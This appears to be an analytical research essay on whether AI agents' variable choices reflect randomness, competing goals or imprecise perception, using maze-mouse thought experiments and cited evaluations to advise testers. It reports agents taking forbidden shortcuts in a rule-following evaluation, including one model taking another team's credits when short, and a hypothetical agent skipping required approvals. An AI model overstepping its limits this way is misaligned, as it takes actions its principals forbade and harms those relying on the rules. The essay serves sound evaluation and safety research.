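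Ten models ran seven tasks in eight variants, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. In the seven variants where the official procedure worked, they completed the task in 98.9% of valid runs. A consistency score based on success would be close to its maximum there, but 49 of the shortcuts occurred in those same variants. (About 18 of the 86 came from two variants that permitted the shortcut, so those runs don't show an agent breaking a rule.)

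Most cases came from a few tasks and models, so the 5.1% doesn't describe a typical agent in a typical task. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of cases from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, while telling the agent that the task was critical made no difference.

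Much of the variation is therefore between models and situations, as the averaging reading would predict, but some of it is chance. If all three runs of each model, task and variant agreed, the number of shortcuts in any variant would be a multiple of three. The standard variant had 4, so at least one combination of model and task had mixed results. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the blocked variant three times on each of the three tasks with the most cases. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, so at least one combination was mixed there too. These totals don't show how many combinations were mixed, but readers can count them in the published run records.

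The records also give some evidence about when the agent chooses. A review aided by language models confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut to finish its task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, it tried the official procedure first, whereas a simple form of the mixture reading would suggest that it starts with the shortcut. But the records would look similar if an agent followed the same rule in every run, trying the official procedure and using the shortcut only if that failed.

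The closest example of whole runs committing to different goals comes from groups of agents. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), 20 copies of Opus 4.8 chose positions under two competing rewards. In one nearly balanced setting, seven of eight runs settled around one reward and the eighth settled around the other. The copies could see their neighbors' positions and earned a bonus for standing together, so the agreement within each run may be weak evidence of how one copy would behave alone.

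In the blocked variant of the budget task, the official steps leave the service 500 credits short. In one pair of runs, GLM-5.1 then took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show whether either model's choice varies by chance from run to run. To test this in a single agent, a tester could save several of its runs when the shortfall appears and continue each one many times, to see whether the same saved run can still lead to different choices.

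## What does each reading imply about the agent's goals?

If an agent resumed from the same saved point in a run can still make different choices, its choice is partly random from that point on. This does not show that the agent has two competing goals, nor would always making the same choice show that it has only one. A choice curve is only one piece of evidence about an agent's goals, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

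### Sharp switches

Three hypothetical mice stand at a fork 20 tiles from the corner. All of them go to the cheese when it is less than 20 tiles away and to the corner when the cheese is farther.

- The first mouse has two goals. The cheese pulls with a strength of 30 − λ and the corner with a strength of 10, and the mouse always follows the stronger pull.
- The second has one goal, which is to reach either landmark as soon as possible, so it goes to the nearer one.
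- The third wants only cheese but can't see farther than 20 tiles. When it sees no cheese it tries the corner, because that is where the cheese was in training.

The three mice have identical instance curves, and repeated runs always agree. To tell the mice apart, a tester has to change something other than λ. If the tester moves the corner to 15 tiles from the fork, the second mouse switches at 15 tiles and the other two still switch at 20. Better eyesight would change only the third mouse's threshold. How a threshold moves is therefore better evidence about goals than how sharp the switch is.

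A repeatable choice may not involve either candidate goal. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time on one dilemma, whichever value B stood for.

### Random choices

A mouse that wants only cheese may choose at random between two equal pieces at equal distances. Its runs fit the mixture reading if it picks one at the start and walks straight there, and the weighing reading if it wavers on the way, but it has the same single goal in both cases.

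*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses attempts to make agents easier to shut down, including training them to choose randomly between options. In that approach, a random choice counts as having no preference, whereas on the weighing reading it comes from two preferences in balance.

Adding a small bonus to one option can help separate these cases. Suppose an agent chooses A and B equally often, and the tester then makes A slightly better. An agent that was exactly indifferent and always takes the better option will now choose A every time. One that weighs the options might choose A 55% of the time. One that still has no preference after the bonus will stay at 50%.

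Leftover exploration is another possible cause. If the software makes a mouse pick a path at random on 10% of its visits to a fork, a mouse that wants only cheese will take the corner path 5% of the time. That share doesn't depend on the distance to the cheese, so it adds a flat floor to the curve. Softmax policies do produce a slope, but softmax takes only a value for each action as input, and all the values can come from a single goal.

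### Imprecise perception

An agent with one goal can also have a graded curve because it can't tell similar situations apart. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, works out the best policy for an agent in this position. The agent chooses between left and right, and right is the better choice whenever a quantity θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, is above some cutoff. With perfect information it would switch abruptly at the cutoff. But precision is costly, so the agent picks the curve p(θ), its probability of going right, that maximizes

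∫ u(θ) p(θ) dθ − c ∫ p′(θ)² / [p(θ)(1 − p(θ))] dθ

u(θ) is how much better choosing right is than choosing left, and c sets the size of the penalty for precision. The second integral grows with the square of the slope p′(θ), so an abrupt jump would make the penalty infinite. If the agent gets a fixed reward for a correct choice and the cutoff is at 0.5, the best curve is S-shaped and never quite reaches 0 or 1. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) also studies how the shape of such curves depends on how hard it is to tell nearby states apart.

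Higher stakes make the curve steeper. When Zhang raised the reward in a simulation from 20 to 160, the fitted slope parameter doubled and the error rate far from the cutoff fell from about 21% to 1%. The agent's only goal throughout was to be right. Higher stakes would also make a softmax agent's curve steeper, so we can't tell from the steeper curve which kind of agent produced it.

A better test is to keep the rewards fixed and make the situation easier to understand, for example by giving a language model the exact costs instead of a long description. If the choice curve gets steeper, imprecise perception probably contributed to its gradual slope. Zhang makes a similar point about people. A loan application may have been rejected because it was unattractive or because it was poorly understood. Better incentives help only with the first problem, while better information helps with the second.

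If the maze network misjudges a distance, it makes the same mistake on every run of that maze, whereas an animal's perceptual noise can vary from one trial to the next. Poor perception could therefore make the network's threshold vary more between mazes, or it could give the network intermediate choice probabilities within a single maze.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to estimate goals and imperfections together. They represent a language model's goals as a utility function, a formula for how much it values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters account for short-sighted planning, repeated actions, occasional lapses and imprecise choice. Without these parameters, an analyst could mistake a planning error for selfishness. But the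 parameter for imprecise choice doesn't separate evaluating options badly from picking inconsistently among them.

### Several goals or one utility function?

The mouse that always goes to the nearer landmark has one goal, and its choices can be predicted from the maze. Predictable choices are therefore not enough to show that the maze network pursues several goals, depending on context, although Mini and colleagues treat them as evidence that it does.

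Peli and Alex take this alternative seriously. The simplest version gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts both for the time it takes to reach them. Only walking distance should then matter, but straight-line distance also seems to affect the network's choice, which counts against this version. Peli and Alex prefer to describe the network as a coalition of simple rules whose "voting power" varies with context, which they call shard theory.

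They also suggest a utility function that might work. The mouse would gain value every turn according to how close it is to the corner, gain a constant amount for being on the cheese's square, and discount the future. It would not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Peli and Alex are skeptical of such models but think they "deserve a fair shot."

A commenter on their post expected that as agents improve, a single consistent objective would come to predict their behavior better than shards do, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability. The commenter thought the maze network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task, since it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a network with a quarter of the channels per layer. He also thought that agents made of shards could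 still plan for consequences, and he offered a bet.

Turner and a commenter discussed testing DreamerV3, a training method in which the agent learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. The commenter would have bet at even odds that a Dreamer agent would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, compared with about 69% for the original network. Turner would have been "somewhat surprised" by that result and very surprised by a rate over 99%. The exchange ended without an experiment.

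The result would have shown how well cheese-seeking generalizes, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute about goals. An agent that reaches the cheese in 99% of mazes could have a single objective, or a strong pull toward the cheese and a weak one toward the corner.

The two descriptions also overlap. The first hypothetical mouse has two pulls, but it also maximizes one utility function when it compares 30 − λ with 10. Brown and Young could predict their agents' choices fairly well from one score per object, which looks like a single scale of value. But agents trained on one object and then another still favored features of the first, so one scale can contain several learned values.

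A fixed set of preferences can also include conditions. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog may have preferred all along to eat the thing unless told not to, in which case its goals didn't change. With enough conditions, a utility function can fit almost any behavior, so a better test is whether a reasonably simple one predicts choices in situations it wasn't fitted to.

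Abels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models playing three games about shared resources. Models of behavior fitted to one game predicted behavior in the others to some extent, which suggests that the language models' preferences are partly stable. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behavior in the games.

### Evidence from single mazes

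How soft the switch is in one maze, or how often two runs agree, does little to settle which reading is right, because either kind of agent could have any degree of randomness.

Comparing totals from two tests can suggest a change of goals where there is none. Suppose a mouse slightly prefers the cheese in 60% of mazes and strongly prefers the corner in the other 40%. If it always takes its most likely move in the first test, it goes to the cheese in 60% of runs. If it samples its moves in the second test, it might go to the cheese 55% of the time in the first group of mazes and 5% in the second, or 35% overall. The mouse now goes to the corner in most runs, although its preference in each maze hasn't changed between tests.

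Economists have faced this problem when comparing what people choose with how much they say each option is worth. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 747 experiments with a safer and a riskier option. In about 70–80% of them, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. Researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that preferences are unstable or that one of the methods is faulty. But once the analysis allowed for noise and differences between people, 80–90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

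A stricter test compared each person's choices with the same person's valuations. Under some assumptions about noise, it rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data, but the deviations had no consistent direction. Comparisons of totals were too weak to detect these deviations. A tester who wants to know whether an agent's preferences change between two conditions should likewise run the same mazes in both and compare the agent's choices maze by maze.

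Maps of the policy over a whole maze give more direct evidence on the dispute. The mouse sees the entire maze from the start, so it learns nothing new on the way. With a fixed utility function and a constant discount rate, a path that is best at the fork is still best one step later. If the most likely move at one square leads toward the cheese and the most likely move at the next leads back, that is evidence against such a function. It isn't proof, because a network that evaluates moves imprecisely could also reverse occasionally. Peli and Alex weakly suspect that the network's priorities change with its position. They note that statistics from the decision square alone can't show this, since they cover only one moment in each maze.

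Changing the network's internal activity gives a different kind of evidence. When Mini and colleagues set one of 32,768 internal values high, the mouse often headed for the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The network evidently has an internal signal for the cheese's location that affects its moves. But an agent with a single utility function would need such a signal too, so this finding fits both descriptions.

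### Do abler agents become more consistent?

The commenter's prediction was about how agents change as they improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence from language models available in 2025 in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split a model's error into a consistent part, bias squared, and an inconsistent part, variance. In the Qwen3 family, the inconsistent share of the error was smaller for larger models on easy questions but larger on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Errors also became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted. The paper predicts that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures probably won't serve any stable goal.

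The share of a model's error that is inconsistent does not show how effectively the model pursues a goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is inconsistent, but the total error is so small that the model could still pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and the "Hot Mess" paper now calls the inconsistent share "error-incoherence."

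### What a 5% failure rate can mean

Whether an agent's choices are random or repeatable affects how likely repeated testing is to reveal a problem, even when nobody knows the agent's goals. Suppose two agents each take a forbidden shortcut in 5% of runs. The first has an independent 5% chance of taking it on every run of every instance, so 100 runs of one instance have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including the shortcut at least once. The second takes it every time on 5% of instances and never on the rest, so 100 runs of one randomly chosen instance have only a 5% chance of including it at all.

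This table adds a third agent, which fails half the time in 10% of instances and never in the rest.

| | Every instance fails 5% of the time | 10% of instances fail half the time | 5% of instances fail every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of one instance include a failure | 99.4% | 10% | 5% |
| One run each of 100 instances includes a failure | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| An instance that failed once fails again when re-run | 5% | 50% | 100% |
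| At least two of three runs of an instance fail | 0.7% | 5% | 5% |

A tester who wants to find failures should therefore start with many different instances, which works equally well for all three agents. Re-running the failed instances then shows which kind of agent it is. If five instances failed and the tester runs each ten more times, the first agent will fail in about 2 or 3 of those 50 runs and the second in all 50. A hundred runs of a single prompt without a failure are very little evidence about other prompts.

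The remedies differ too. If the failures are independent draws, a user can often fix one by trying again, and a majority vote over three runs cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.7%. Neither helps if the instance determines the outcome. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance but not the bias. They point out that repeated attempts are often impractical for agents acting in the world, since nobody can undo a payment or a deleted file to try again.

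If someone sends the same prompt 1,000 times a day, the first agent will fail about 50 times, while the second will fail either every time or never.

Predictions for new situations depend on what causes the failures. Suppose the second agent skips a required approval whenever a request mentions a deadline that day, which 5% of the test requests do. If 40% of requests mention one at the end of the quarter, the failure rate will rise to 40%, which can't be predicted from the 5% average alone. The first agent's rate would stay at 5% if its chance of failing really is the same for every request. But independent draws don't guarantee a stable rate, because an agent that weighs two goals would fail more often as the shortcut became more attractive.

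Looking for a cause in the requests is worthwhile only if there is one. Suppose five of 100 requests fail, and the tester has recorded 50 unrelated features, each present in half of the requests. The chance that all five failures share a given feature is 1/32, so on average one or two features will be common to all five by luck. Re-running the five requests first shows whether they fail consistently enough for the cause to be in the request.

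The next step is to edit a failing request one feature at a time. With the second agent, one run after each edit is enough, because the failure disappears only when an edit removes its cause. With the first agent, 95% of runs succeed after any edit, even a meaningless one, so a developer who changes a word and sees the next run succeed may not have fixed anything. For that agent, it makes more sense to compare successful and failed runs of the same request, find the step where they diverge, and make failure less likely there.
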